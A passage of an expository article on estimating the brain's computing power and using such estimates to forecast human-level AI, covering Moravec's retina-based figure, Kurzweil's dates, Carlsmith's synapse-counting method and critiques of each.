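# Estimating the computation needed for human-level AI from the brain, and the objection from perception and embodiment

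## What the estimates count and how they become dates

People estimate the brain's computing power to find out how fast a computer would have to be to do what a human brain does. They usually count something in the brain, such as the signals that pass between nerve cells each second, and convert the count into computer operations. Many have then used the result to forecast when artificial intelligence (AI) will match human intelligence. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2004) traces his own attempts to the early 1970s, when work on computer vision convinced him that the computers of the time were far too slow. More recently, Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, uses "brain-equivalents" as a rough measure of the world's computing capacity.

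Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI to arrive soon after hardware matched the brain's computing power. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, thinks the brain can suggest how much computing power human-level AI might need, but not when it will arrive. The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, count information instead of operations, and estimate that human behaviour runs at only about ten bits per second. Critics reply that no rate of bits or operations measures how hard a task is to solve, and they often cite seeing, walking and handling objects. Moravec, who made the best-known hardware forecast, also wrote the best-known statement of what people now call Moravec's paradox, the observation that adult reasoning tasks were easier for machines than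 a small child's perception and movement.

### Bits and information rates

In the game of Twenty Questions, one player thinks of a thing and the other tries to identify it by asking yes/no questions. A well-chosen question cuts the remaining possibilities in half, so twenty such questions can single out one thing among 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Each answer supplies one bit, which is the information gained from a yes/no question whose two answers were equally likely.

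An answer supplies less information if the guesser could have predicted it. In information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, an outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. *Information Theory and Cognition* (Sayood, 2018) defines entropy as the average of that quantity over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads carries about 0.15 bits and tails about 3.32. The entropy is therefore 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or roughly 0.47 bits per toss, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin.

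An information rate is the number of bits per second that get through a channel, such as a nerve or a telephone line. Noise has to come off the total. If X is what went in and Y is what came out, then *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* gives Shannon's rate as

R = [H(X) − H(X|Y)] ÷ t

where H(X) is the entropy of the input, H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the input that remains for someone who has seen the output, and t is the time in seconds. Suppose the two players are on the telephone and get through twenty ideal questions in forty seconds. On a clear line the answers convey half a bit per second. If the line is so bad that "yes" and "no" sound alike, one bit of uncertainty remains after every answer and the rate is zero, however much the first player talks. The highest rate a channel can reach is its capacity.

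The same arithmetic works for a person performing a task, once someone decides which differences in behaviour count. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, uses typing as its example. The choice of key carries information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder adds no bits because the text stays the same. A behavioural bit rate therefore depends on the task and on what counts as a different result.

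A forecaster can use an information rate to estimate how much sensor data must reach a machine and how quickly the machine must select among possible actions, but not how much computation happens in between. Entropy depends on the probabilities of the possible messages, so two equally probable messages carry the same number of bits even if one took a second to work out and the other a year.

### Storage, operations and training

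Storage is the amount of data a system can hold, rather than a rate, and is measured in bits or bytes (eight bits each). In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, for a total of 10¹⁴ bytes. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* uses the same number of synapses but allows about 5 bits for each, which gives an upper bound a little over half as large as Moravec's total. Sharma uses 10¹⁵ bytes. Forecasters can use these figures to estimate how much memory a machine might need.

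Most forecasts nevertheless concentrate on speed, and in the 1990s there was a reason to. Moravec observed, as did the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), that computers had long come with about one byte of memory for each operation per second. A machine fast enough to match the brain would probably have had enough memory as well.

Computer speed is commonly measured in FLOP/s or MIPS. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Moravec used MIPS, millions of computer instructions per second, so 100 million MIPS is 10¹⁴ instructions per second. An instruction is not the same as a FLOP, and even MIPS figures for two computers can be hard to compare. Anders Sandberg complained in 1998 that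 they depend on the test program and the design of the chip. Moravec answered that the tests he relied on usually agreed to within a factor of two. That difference seems small compared with the disagreement over the brain itself, for which Carlsmith finds estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible.

Part of that spread comes from the choice of what to count. Sharma says the question of how much computation a brain does "has no canonical answer", because one person counts only the signals that cross synapses and another also counts the slower chemical processes around them. Carlsmith uses a figure in FLOP/s to mean a number of operations per second that would be enough for a computer to perform the brain's tasks, given the right program, enough memory, and connections fast enough to keep the processors busy. Such a figure doesn't imply that the brain itself does arithmetic.

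Running compute is the number of operations per second that a finished AI system uses. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce the system by learning from examples or practice, and it can be far larger. ResNet-152, a program that recognises images, needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture, but its training took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many, according to figures that Carlsmith cites. A chip that cost around $10,000 in 2020 could perform about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At that rate, it could classify ten thousand pictures in a second, while training the program would take it a little over a day.

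Moravec anticipated the difference. He expected big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as any that would fit inside a robot, to do the learning once and copy the results into every robot sold.

Forecasters can use running compute to judge what sort of machine could operate a human-level system at human speed, and what that might cost. Training compute affects whether anyone could afford to create the system. The classic forecasts use running compute to predict hardware parity, the point at which a computer performs as many operations per second as an estimate assigns to the brain.

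### The date formula

If the computing power that a fixed sum buys keeps doubling at a steady pace, the date of parity follows from a short formula:

years to parity = doubling time × log₂(operations required ÷ operations affordable now)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, questioned how closely progress in AI depended on hardware, and Moravec replied with a toy model that illustrates the formula. A researcher's computer starts at 100 MIPS, full human performance takes 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. The gap is a factor of a million, or just under twenty doublings, so the hardware is ready in about year 20. Moravec also considered giving each researcher a hundred times as much to spend on computing, which makes the hardware ready in year 14.

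The date when the computation becomes affordable therefore depends on who is assumed to be paying. In 1998, Moravec and Bostrom both worked with a requirement of 10¹⁴ operations per second, but their dates are decades apart at the extremes. Moravec wanted the power in a machine costing about $1,000 and got the 2020s. Bostrom considered the world's fastest supercomputer, which then ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Reaching the requirement would take about six more doublings, which he estimated would happen between 2004 and 2008, depending on whether a doubling took 12 months or 18.

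The date depends on the logarithm of the required computation, so even a large error in the requirement has a limited effect on the date. A tenfold error equals log₂(10), or 3.32, doublings, which take about five years at 18 months each. Bostrom similarly estimated that a requirement ten times as high would add "three to five years". The table gives the delay for larger errors and for other doubling times.

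| True requirement, compared with the estimate | Doubling every 5.2 months | Every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 1.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times higher | 1.4 years | 3.3 years | 5.0 years | 5.6 years |
| 100 times higher | 2.9 years | 6.6 years | 10.0 years | 11.3 years |
| 10,000 times higher | 5.8 years | 13.3 years | 19.9 years | 22.6 years |

The bottom row covers the whole of Carlsmith's plausible range, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At the 18-month pace, this range leaves the date of parity uncertain by about twenty years, even if everything else is known. That uncertainty matters a lot for whether to expect parity this decade, but much less for whether it is centuries away.

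An error in the doubling time, by contrast, changes the wait in direct proportion. With a million-fold gap to close, a doubling time of 12 months gives twenty years and one of 24 months gives forty. In Moravec's forecasts, a more demanding target was offset by faster progress. In the mid-1980s he thought the brain's work would take 10¹³ operations per second, and expected a $10,000 computer to supply them by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised the requirement to 10¹⁴ and cut the price to $1,000. Together these changes required a hundred times more computation per dollar, but his new date was about 2030 because new data showed computing costs falling faster than he had assumed.

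The first and last doubling times in the table measure different things. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, with a range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. That figure is based on the chips' advertised peak speeds, and the gains came in spurts as buyers moved to new generations of chip. Training compute for the leading language models has grown much faster, doubling every 5.2 months since 2020, partly because chips have improved but also because companies have bought many more of them and run them for longer. The cost of training has risen about 3.5-fold a year, so extending the 5.2-month trend means forecasting budgets as well as chips.

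### From parity to capability

The formula gives a date for the hardware. To turn this into a date for human-level AI, a forecaster must also assume that capability follows soon after the hardware. Moravec stated this assumption openly. He held that the performance of AI programs tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get access to faster machines, and in his exchange with Hanson he called computer power "the pacing factor for AI".

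Hanson doubted that this held everywhere. Many researchers had deliberately chosen problems where they thought the obstacle was how much a program knew, and he saw no particular reason for progress on those problems to track processor speed. Moravec partly conceded the point, writing that other bottlenecks would appear if someone handed a few researchers an enormous computer overnight. He doubted that the ten well-funded researchers in his toy model could get through enough trial and error by year 14.

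One way to picture the dispute is to add a lag to the end of the formula, between the date of parity and the date of human-level AI. Moravec's forecast holds only if the lag is short. If nobody knows how to write or train the program, the lag could be decades, and the date of parity would be little help in predicting the date of human-level AI. The lag could also be negative, if someone finds a way to do the brain's tasks with far fewer operations than estimated.

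### Two meanings of "human-level"

The length of the lag also depends on what the machine has to do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of researchers, sets the very broad target of unaided machines that can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which includes plumbing, nursing and picking fruit. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a narrower target, testing cognitive abilities against those of a well-educated person. It deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch, on the grounds that these concern the quality of a body's sensors and moving parts more than the mind, so a system could pass every test without being able to handle objects.

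Moravec had the broad meaning in mind. He forecast "humanlike robots", and he pictured human abilities as a landscape slowly flooding with machine competence, with locomotion and hand-eye coordination among the highest peaks, which would flood last. Carlsmith asks about cognitive tasks, and where a task also needs a body, he counts only the brain's part in it. Such an estimate would include the computation for controlling a hand, but it would not show whether anyone can build the hand.

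*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), an economics paper, shows how much the choice can affect the date. It divides all work into cognitive and physical tasks and assigns each task the amount of computing needed to replace one unit of human labour. This amount is modest and finite for cognitive tasks, far higher for physical tasks, and infinite for some physical tasks. If these amounts are used as the operations required in the date formula, the narrow kind of human-level AI has a date but the broad kind never arrives. The infinite requirement is an assumption of the model, not a measurement, but a much smaller difference would still separate the two dates. If physical tasks took ten thousand times as much computing as cognitive ones, the broad kind would come about twenty years later at an 18-month doubling time, even with no lag.

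## The view that human-level AI arrives when hardware matches the brain

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from one of its physical skills, eyesight, because he had spent years trying to make robots see. Programs that judged distance by comparing two views of the same scene first convinced him that computers were too slow. His laboratory's PDP-10, a mainframe that ran at just under 1 MIPS, could not run them in real time.

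Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, disagreed. In a 2004 retrospective, Moravec recalls that McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs instead. McCarthy joked that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec estimated the brain's computing speed by comparing its switching operations with those in computer circuits, and got about 10¹² operations per second, a million times the speed of the PDP-10. In 1974 he suggested that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme might connect a million of Intel's new single-chip computers within ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the decade he had realised that no such project was coming.

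In terms of the date formula, McCarthy thought the years to parity were already zero and the whole wait was lag, while Moravec attributed nearly all of the wait to hardware. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, agreed with McCarthy. According to Foresight Institute's *HEPP*, he was still insisting in 2007 that current processing power was adequate. In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec called this attitude "a giant mistake". He thought McCarthy and others had hoped to get full intelligence by copying the conscious surface of thought, when most of what makes people capable is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second.

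### From the retina to the whole brain

By the mid-1980s Moravec had stopped estimating the brain's computing power by counting switches, because a nervous system might need a great many signals to produce a simple result. He wanted to estimate the computation needed for the result itself, so he looked for a piece of nerve tissue whose job a computer could already do, and chose the retina.

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, with about 100 million nerve cells, or neurons. It does some processing of its own before it sends anything to the brain. About a million fibres leave it, and each carries signals from one small patch of the image, indicating how the light there differs across space or time. Moravec treated this as a million detections of edges or motion, repeated about ten times per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such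 detection, so

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If all of it computes as densely as the retina does, then

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec's estimate is much less than a simulation of the brain would need. Spread over 100 billion neurons, it allows 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, and a neuron can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses per second. Moravec had in mind very efficient programs that use whatever methods suit a computer to reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together.

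An advantage of this approach is that it includes every mechanism contributing to the retina's performance. Moravec could therefore answer the commentator Paul Hughes, who objected that structures inside each neuron might be doing further computation. The answer holds only if the retina detects nothing but edges and motion, and Moravec acknowledged this by adding "unless the retina provides results no one yet suspects". Carlsmith discusses that doubt in his review of such estimates.

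Moravec checked his total against chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue narrowly beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined 200 million positions per second, and chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position. At chess, Deep Blue was therefore equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply one-thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would make the close match consistent with the estimate.

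But nobody had measured that fraction. If the brain were worth 10¹⁶ instructions per second, a fraction of about 1/3,000 would explain the match just as well. The check seems more useful against low estimates, since at 10¹² Deep Blue would have had three times the computing power of Kasparov's entire brain. Even then, it works only if a person and a machine need similar amounts of computation to play equally well. Kurzweil's description of chess gives a reason to doubt this, since he says people recognise patterns on the board while the machines search enormous trees of possible moves.

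Moravec's memory estimate was a second check. His figures of 10¹⁴ bytes and 10¹⁴ instructions per second matched the usual ratio for computers, at which a machine takes about a second to run through its whole memory. He thought buyers preserved that ratio because they found slower machines tiresome and machines with less memory cramped. It is hard to put much weight on the match, because the figure of one byte per synapse was a round guess and Moravec himself listed machines that depart from the ratio, from video processors to time-lapse security cameras.

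### The $1,000 machine

The largest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to pass 100 million within a decade. He didn't expect anyone to use them for AI, because he saw no reason to spend twenty million dollars on one artificial person "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available." He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their computers cost about $1,000.

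To estimate when that machine would arrive, Moravec extended a chart of how much computing power $1,000 had bought since 1900. That amount had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. He put a $1,000 personal computer at 1 MIPS in 1990. By a rough calculation, reaching 100 million MIPS from there takes 26.6 doublings, which would be complete in about 2017 at 12 months each or about 2030 at 18 months. Moravec's own forecast was the 2020s, with home computers reaching that power before 2030.

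He knew that engineers were predicting an end to this growth. They had also predicted one in the mid-1970s, when the smallest features on a chip approached 3 micrometres, but the industry then sped up. He expected existing methods to last another decade, after which components that exploit quantum interference might take over.

Someone could accept the rest of the argument and still question the $1,000 threshold. Grace (2015) calculated that a $1,000 computer used for 40 hours a week over a few years would cost about 16 cents an hour, while the work of the person it replaced could be worth several hundred times as much. She expected someone to build the machine by the time it cost $1 million, which would be a bit over a decade earlier than the $1,000 threshold implies.

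### Volume or neurons

The multiplier of 100,000 is the weakest step in the derivation. It is a ratio of volumes, but Moravec also gives neuron counts of 100 billion for the brain and 100 million for the retina. By neuron count, the brain is only 1,000 times as large, and the total falls from 10¹⁴ to 10¹² instructions per second. His figures imply 10 instructions per second for a neuron in the retina and 1,000 for an average neuron in the brain.

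In the published commentaries, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg wrote that volume was a poor guide because the brain and retina are built so differently. By neuron count, he put the brain at 1,000 to 10,000 times the retina, based on 10¹¹ to 10¹² neurons in the brain. He concluded that Moravec's total might be "one or two orders of magnitude too small", but his multiplier is smaller than Moravec's and would lower the total. A separate estimate by Sandberg did come out higher. He grouped the neurons of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, into about 10⁸ columns and assumed that each connects to 1 percent of the others, for 10¹⁴ links in all. At 100 signals per second on each link and one instruction per signal, the cortex needs 10¹⁶ instructions per second.

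The table converts these estimates into dates for a $1,000 machine, starting again from 1 MIPS in 1990.

| Basis of the estimate | Operations required | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina × 1,000 (neuron count) | 10¹² per second | 2010 | 2020 |
| Retina × 10,000 (Sandberg's higher neuron count) | 10¹³ per second | 2013 | 2025 |
| Retina × 100,000 (volume) | 10¹⁴ per second | 2017 | 2030 |
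| Signals between cortical columns | 10¹⁶ per second | 2023 | 2040 |

The choice between neurons and volume therefore moves the date by seven to ten years. The lower figure is riskier for Moravec's larger claim, because it implies that capable machines should appear sooner.

Moravec had used neuron counts himself in the 1980s, but he changed his mind because the brain's neurons tend to be much bigger than the retina's. He argued that the same materials and energy could make either two small neurons or one of twice the size, so evolution should have favoured whichever gave the most computation per cubic millimetre, regardless of the number of cells. A large neuron with ten thousand synapses might compute as much as fifty small ones.

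This is a reasonable argument for preferring volume, but it doesn't show that the retina is typical. In *ripples and puddles*, Moravec wrote that most of the brain was still mysterious, but that all its neurons seemed to do about as much work as those in the visual system. Taken literally, this would support scaling by neuron count, which gives the lower total. He also conceded to Sandberg that the retina was unusual, and that he would have used another structure if he'd had a convincing computer equivalent. Because the retina has to be thin and transparent, it may have evolved to fit more computation into a given volume than ordinary tissue does, which would make his total too high. Or the same constraint may have ruled out better designs that the rest of the brain could use, which would make his total too low.

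Agreement between authors doesn't settle the matter either. *Brain limits* scales up an estimate for the retina by cell count and gets 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations per second for the brain, "in good agreement" with Moravec. But its multipliers run from 100 to 10,000, so it must have started with about 10¹⁰ operations per second for the retina, ten times Moravec's retina figure.

### Why computing power set the pace

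Moravec's evidence that software keeps up with hardware came mostly from thirty years of computer vision. With 1 MIPS, a program could follow a white line. With 10 MIPS it could track complicated grey patches, well enough to guide a cruise missile, and with 100 MIPS it could follow a road. He expected finding three-dimensional objects in clutter to take 10,000 MIPS.

That last example is the strongest evidence, because programs could already do the task in about an hour on a 10-MIPS computer and lacked only speed. The same work would take under four seconds at 10,000 MIPS. The easier tasks are less clear evidence, since researchers were inventing better methods in the same decades that their computers improved. But slow computers also delay the invention of methods. A researcher who waits an hour for each result can try only a few ideas in a day, and Moravec remarked that careers were too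 short for experiments much more elaborate than these.

Faster machines also changed how people made the programs. At the end of the 1980s, when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Speech recognition changed similarly. In 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated Sphinx II, which had learned to recognise words using hundreds of hours of recordings from thousands of volunteers. Moravec argued that a program on a powerful machine can weigh so many hypotheses, with so many adjustable settings, that a learning procedure chooses the settings better than an overworked programmer.

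This partly answers Hanson's worry about fields where progress was limited by how much knowledge a program had. If programs can learn from examples, more computing power lets them acquire knowledge that nobody has to write down. Moravec thought the brain acquires knowledge in much the same way. The human genome holds only a few billion bits, too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons, so most of the detail has to come from experience.

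Moravec imagined factory computers doing the learning for robots. For a robot with a human-scale brain, they would run at about 10¹⁷ instructions per second. If price rises in proportion to power, a factory computer would cost $1 million when the robot's computer costs $1,000. Moravec did not say how long the factory computer would have to run, so his forecast does not include an estimate of training compute.

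One objection to this view was that computers had improved enormously since the 1950s and AI had not. Moravec replied that AI research had not benefited from the improvement. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. Laboratories with shrinking budgets had bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones, going from mainframes that cost millions of dollars to workstations that cost $10,000. Once prices were so low that there was no reason to economise further, the power available to AI programs rose to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998, and robots began to drive across the country.

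Chess was Moravec's main exception, because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. Between 1956 and 1997, chess programs went from hopeless beginners to world champion, while the number of move sequences they could explore grew ten-millionfold. Moravec thought this growth mattered most, but he also credited a few good ideas, libraries of openings and endings, and careful tuning of how the programs scored a position.

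Włodzisław Duch, who worked on computational models of the brain, was surprised that Moravec put so much emphasis on speed. The Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences its computers would make per second, but it achieved little. Duch thought the right structure was necessary as well as speed. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is a thousand times smaller than a person's, while by his estimate AI researchers had been working with computers a hundred million times too weak.

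The mouse example shows that a lack of hardware could by itself explain the failures, but not that enough hardware would lead to success. To argue that it would, Moravec pointed to evolution, which had produced human intelligence by trial and error in at most 10¹⁸ "survival experiments" by his estimate, including failures. Engineers had already repeated much of evolution's progress and could study nature's solutions when they got stuck. He hoped a commercial robot industry would pay for the remaining trials.

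### Kurzweil's estimate and dates

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, reused Moravec's retina figure and added two estimates from other parts of the brain. The neuroscientist Lloyd Watts had written software that locates sounds much as human hearing does, and he estimated that matching human performance would take 10¹¹ calculations per second. The regions responsible contain at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, so Kurzweil multiplied by a thousand and got 10¹⁴. Researchers in Texas had simulated 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement, using about 10⁸ calculations per second. That comes to 10⁴ per neuron, or 10¹⁵ for the whole brain.

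Kurzweil thought the three similar estimates supported one another, and he adopted 10¹⁶ as a conservative figure. However, he scaled up from the retina by weight and from the other two regions by neuron count. If he had used neuron count for all three, the retina-based estimate would have been 10¹², and the estimates would have differed by a factor of a thousand instead of ten.

Like Moravec, he was estimating the computation needed to reproduce what each brain region does. His estimate for copying a particular person's memories and personality, which might require modelling the inner workings of every neuron, was 10¹⁹.

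Kurzweil projected that personal computers would reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2025. He then moved the date to about 2020, for a $1,000 machine, because specialised chips could raise performance per dollar a thousandfold on repetitive work and most of the computing power on the internet sat idle. He thought the software would take about a decade longer, and he expected a computer to pass the Turing test, by conversing indistinguishably from a person, by the end of the 2020s. The publisher's text for his later book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, repeats 2029 as his date for human-level intelligence. His definition of "human levels" is broader than the Turing test because it includes "physical motion through the world".

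Kurzweil thought errors in the brain estimate would make little difference to his forecast. He calculated that it would slip by only about eight years if the estimate were a thousand times too low, and by about fifteen if it were a million times too low. If computing power doubled once a year, the delays would be ten and twenty years. His delays are shorter because he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking, so his dates depend heavily on that acceleration.

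He agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", and in Edge's *The Singularity* he called the software the more controversial half of his forecast. He proposed working out how the brain does things and copying its methods. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his argument that understanding of the brain should grow exponentially too. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, databases of scans and models were growing about as fast, and researchers turned new data into working models quickly.

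Kurzweil had two further reasons for thinking the job was manageable. He estimated that the genome, once compressed, holds only 30 to 100 million bytes of unique information, so the brain's initial design cannot be very long. He also thought a brain region could be simpler to describe than the cells in it, just as a few formulas describe a circuit that multiplies two numbers, even though the physics of each transistor is complicated.

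It is hard to derive a date from Kurzweil's argument that software will develop fast. AI Impacts points out that he never measures software's progress in years or compares it with the progress of hardware. Doubling a scanner's resolution doubles the data, but nobody had shown how much data it takes to understand a brain region well enough to reproduce it. His ten-year lag looks more like a judgement than the result of a calculation.

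### Moravec's later forecast

Moravec later became more cautious about how fast hardware would improve. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), he noted that a typical personal computer had reached about 10,000 MIPS, still a factor of 10,000 short of the brain. Closing that gap would take 13.3 doublings, which would have lasted until about 2021 at the yearly pace he had reported for the 1990s. He now allowed "20 or 30 years", which implies a doubling every 18 to 27 months. He expected a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040.

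Grace, who cites the article by its online date of 2009, thinks Moravec lengthened the forecast because he believed that cost reductions had slowed since 1990. She knew of no evidence for a slowdown and found that 2015 prices fit his earlier chart. The change was also smaller than the article's subtitle might suggest. According to the subtitle, computers will start to rival human intelligence "by 2050", but an earlier version of the article, *Rise of the Robots*, already had the same subtitle.

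The 2008 article also describes how he thought software would keep up. Robots with the power of a lizard's brain, about 20,000 MIPS, would follow fixed programs to do simple chores, perhaps by 2010. At 100,000 MIPS, the level of a mouse, they would learn from success and failure. At five million, the level of a monkey, they would rehearse actions in a simulated world before trying them, and at 100 million they would reason abstractly. Sales of each generation would pay for work on the next. He did not expect the machinery to be an obstacle, since factories already had robot arms good enough for manual work.

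Moravec also said he would be proved wrong if people "someday find specific animal or human skills that elude implementation in robots" even after the robots had enough computing power to match the whole brain. Scientists would then have to work out what brains have that computers lack. In 2008 he saw no evidence of any missing ingredient.

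## The view that the brain gives a hardware budget but no date

Carlsmith asked much the same question as Moravec but did not expect the answer to give a date. He wrote his 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. He consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists.

Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge. If the only bridge across a river contains 100,000 bricks, a builder can conclude that 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Similarly, a sound estimate of the brain's computation would give a budget that is enough for the brain's tasks but could be much larger than the minimum.

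### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to reproduce the signals that brain cells exchange. A neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a fibre that branches to thousands of synapses. Each spike that arrives at a synapse makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith assumes that a process inside a cell matters to the brain's performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends. If so, a program that reproduced the signals could leave out most of the biology.

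The main calculation has three factors:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Many older estimates used a much higher firing rate. In 1998 Bostrom made a similar count, assuming 100 signals per second at each synapse, and got about 10¹⁷. Some neurons can fire that fast, but the brain does not have the energy for all of them to do so. Carlsmith relies on the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, who calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. At one spike per second, Bostrom's count would fall to about 2.5 × 10¹⁵.

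One FLOP per spike is enough if the spike's only relevant effect is to add a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage. The upper figure of 100 would cover the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate of 40 FLOPs to account for how the effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. The rest is a margin for complications that neuroscientists may not understand yet.

A program also has to work out when each neuron fires. The simplest models need about 100 FLOP/s per neuron, while the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the electric currents through a neuron's membrane, needs about a million. For 10¹¹ neurons, that again gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks learning probably fits within another budget of the same size, though he considers it one of the largest uncertainties. He adds nothing for slower chemical signals, the brain's non-neuronal cells or local electric fields,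 mostly because they act slowly or affect whole groups of cells at once. Three equal budgets should triple the total, but he ignores this because the range is so rough.

The result depends heavily on counting computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, this takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, even at one FLOP per update. Carlsmith regards the updates between spikes as an engineering inefficiency, which seems reasonable for a synapse whose strength isn't changing, but less clearly so if learning depends on chemical processes that continue between spikes.

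Dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's signals, could also require more computation than the estimate allows. Carlsmith discusses a 2020 experiment by David Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers and about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, which would be 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. When they removed the effects of one type of receptor from the simulated neuron, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough, so most of the difficulty came from that receptor.

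Carlsmith gives this result little weight on its own. The researchers thought a smaller network might work, and they were trying to match the neuron's voltage and individual spikes with a precision that the brain's tasks may not require. They also proposed a good test, which was to teach a real neuron to do something such a network can do, like recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that simple models leave out a lot.

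The range may also be too high. Carlsmith tried the same kind of counting on Nvidia's V100, a chip whose speed is known. It has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks 10⁹ times per second, so counting one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the count is 200,000 times too high. Counting synapses without knowing how the brain uses them could lead to a similar overestimate. Recordings from animals also suggest a smaller budget, since the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons can often be described with only about ten variables. Carlsmith finds the arguments for smaller budgets more convincing than those for larger ones.

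### Scaling up from vision

Moravec's estimate uses the functional method, which starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. Carlsmith gives this method less weight. One problem with using the retina is that, besides detecting edges and motion, it anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and adapts to a huge range of light levels.

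Newer models of the retina gave much higher estimates. One group trained a neural network to predict the spikes of the salamander retinal cells that send signals to the brain. The network needed about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s even for a single cell, but cells can share most of that computation. Carlsmith divided it among 2,500 cells and got about 10⁷ FLOP/s for each, or 10¹³ for the million such cells in a human retina. Dividing it among the 5 to 15 cells in a typical experiment would have given a figure about 200 times higher. A different network, trained on primate cells, implied 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole retina.

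The brain is 10³ to 10⁶ times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, volume, energy use or synapses. Moravec's figure of 10⁹ operations per second for the retina therefore gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain. Replacing his edge detectors with neural networks raises the estimate to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰, an increase of 10,000 to 100,000 times.

Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence for a higher requirement. Moravec budgeted for useful results such as detecting an edge, while the networks had to reproduce the cells' spikes, and nobody had shown that they needed to be so large. A comparison with image recognition suggests they were wasteful. EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts colour pictures into a thousand categories, needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to handle ten pictures per second. The salamander network used twice as much to process much smaller black-and-white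 images, and it did only the first stage of vision.

EfficientNet-B2 can itself serve as a starting point, if someone can say how much of the visual cortex it replaces. In his middle estimate, Carlsmith supposes that classifying images takes 1 percent of the visual cortex's capacity, or 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the whole brain's. He also supposes that a program would need 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2 to do the task as well as people do. Then

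10¹⁰ FLOP/s × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

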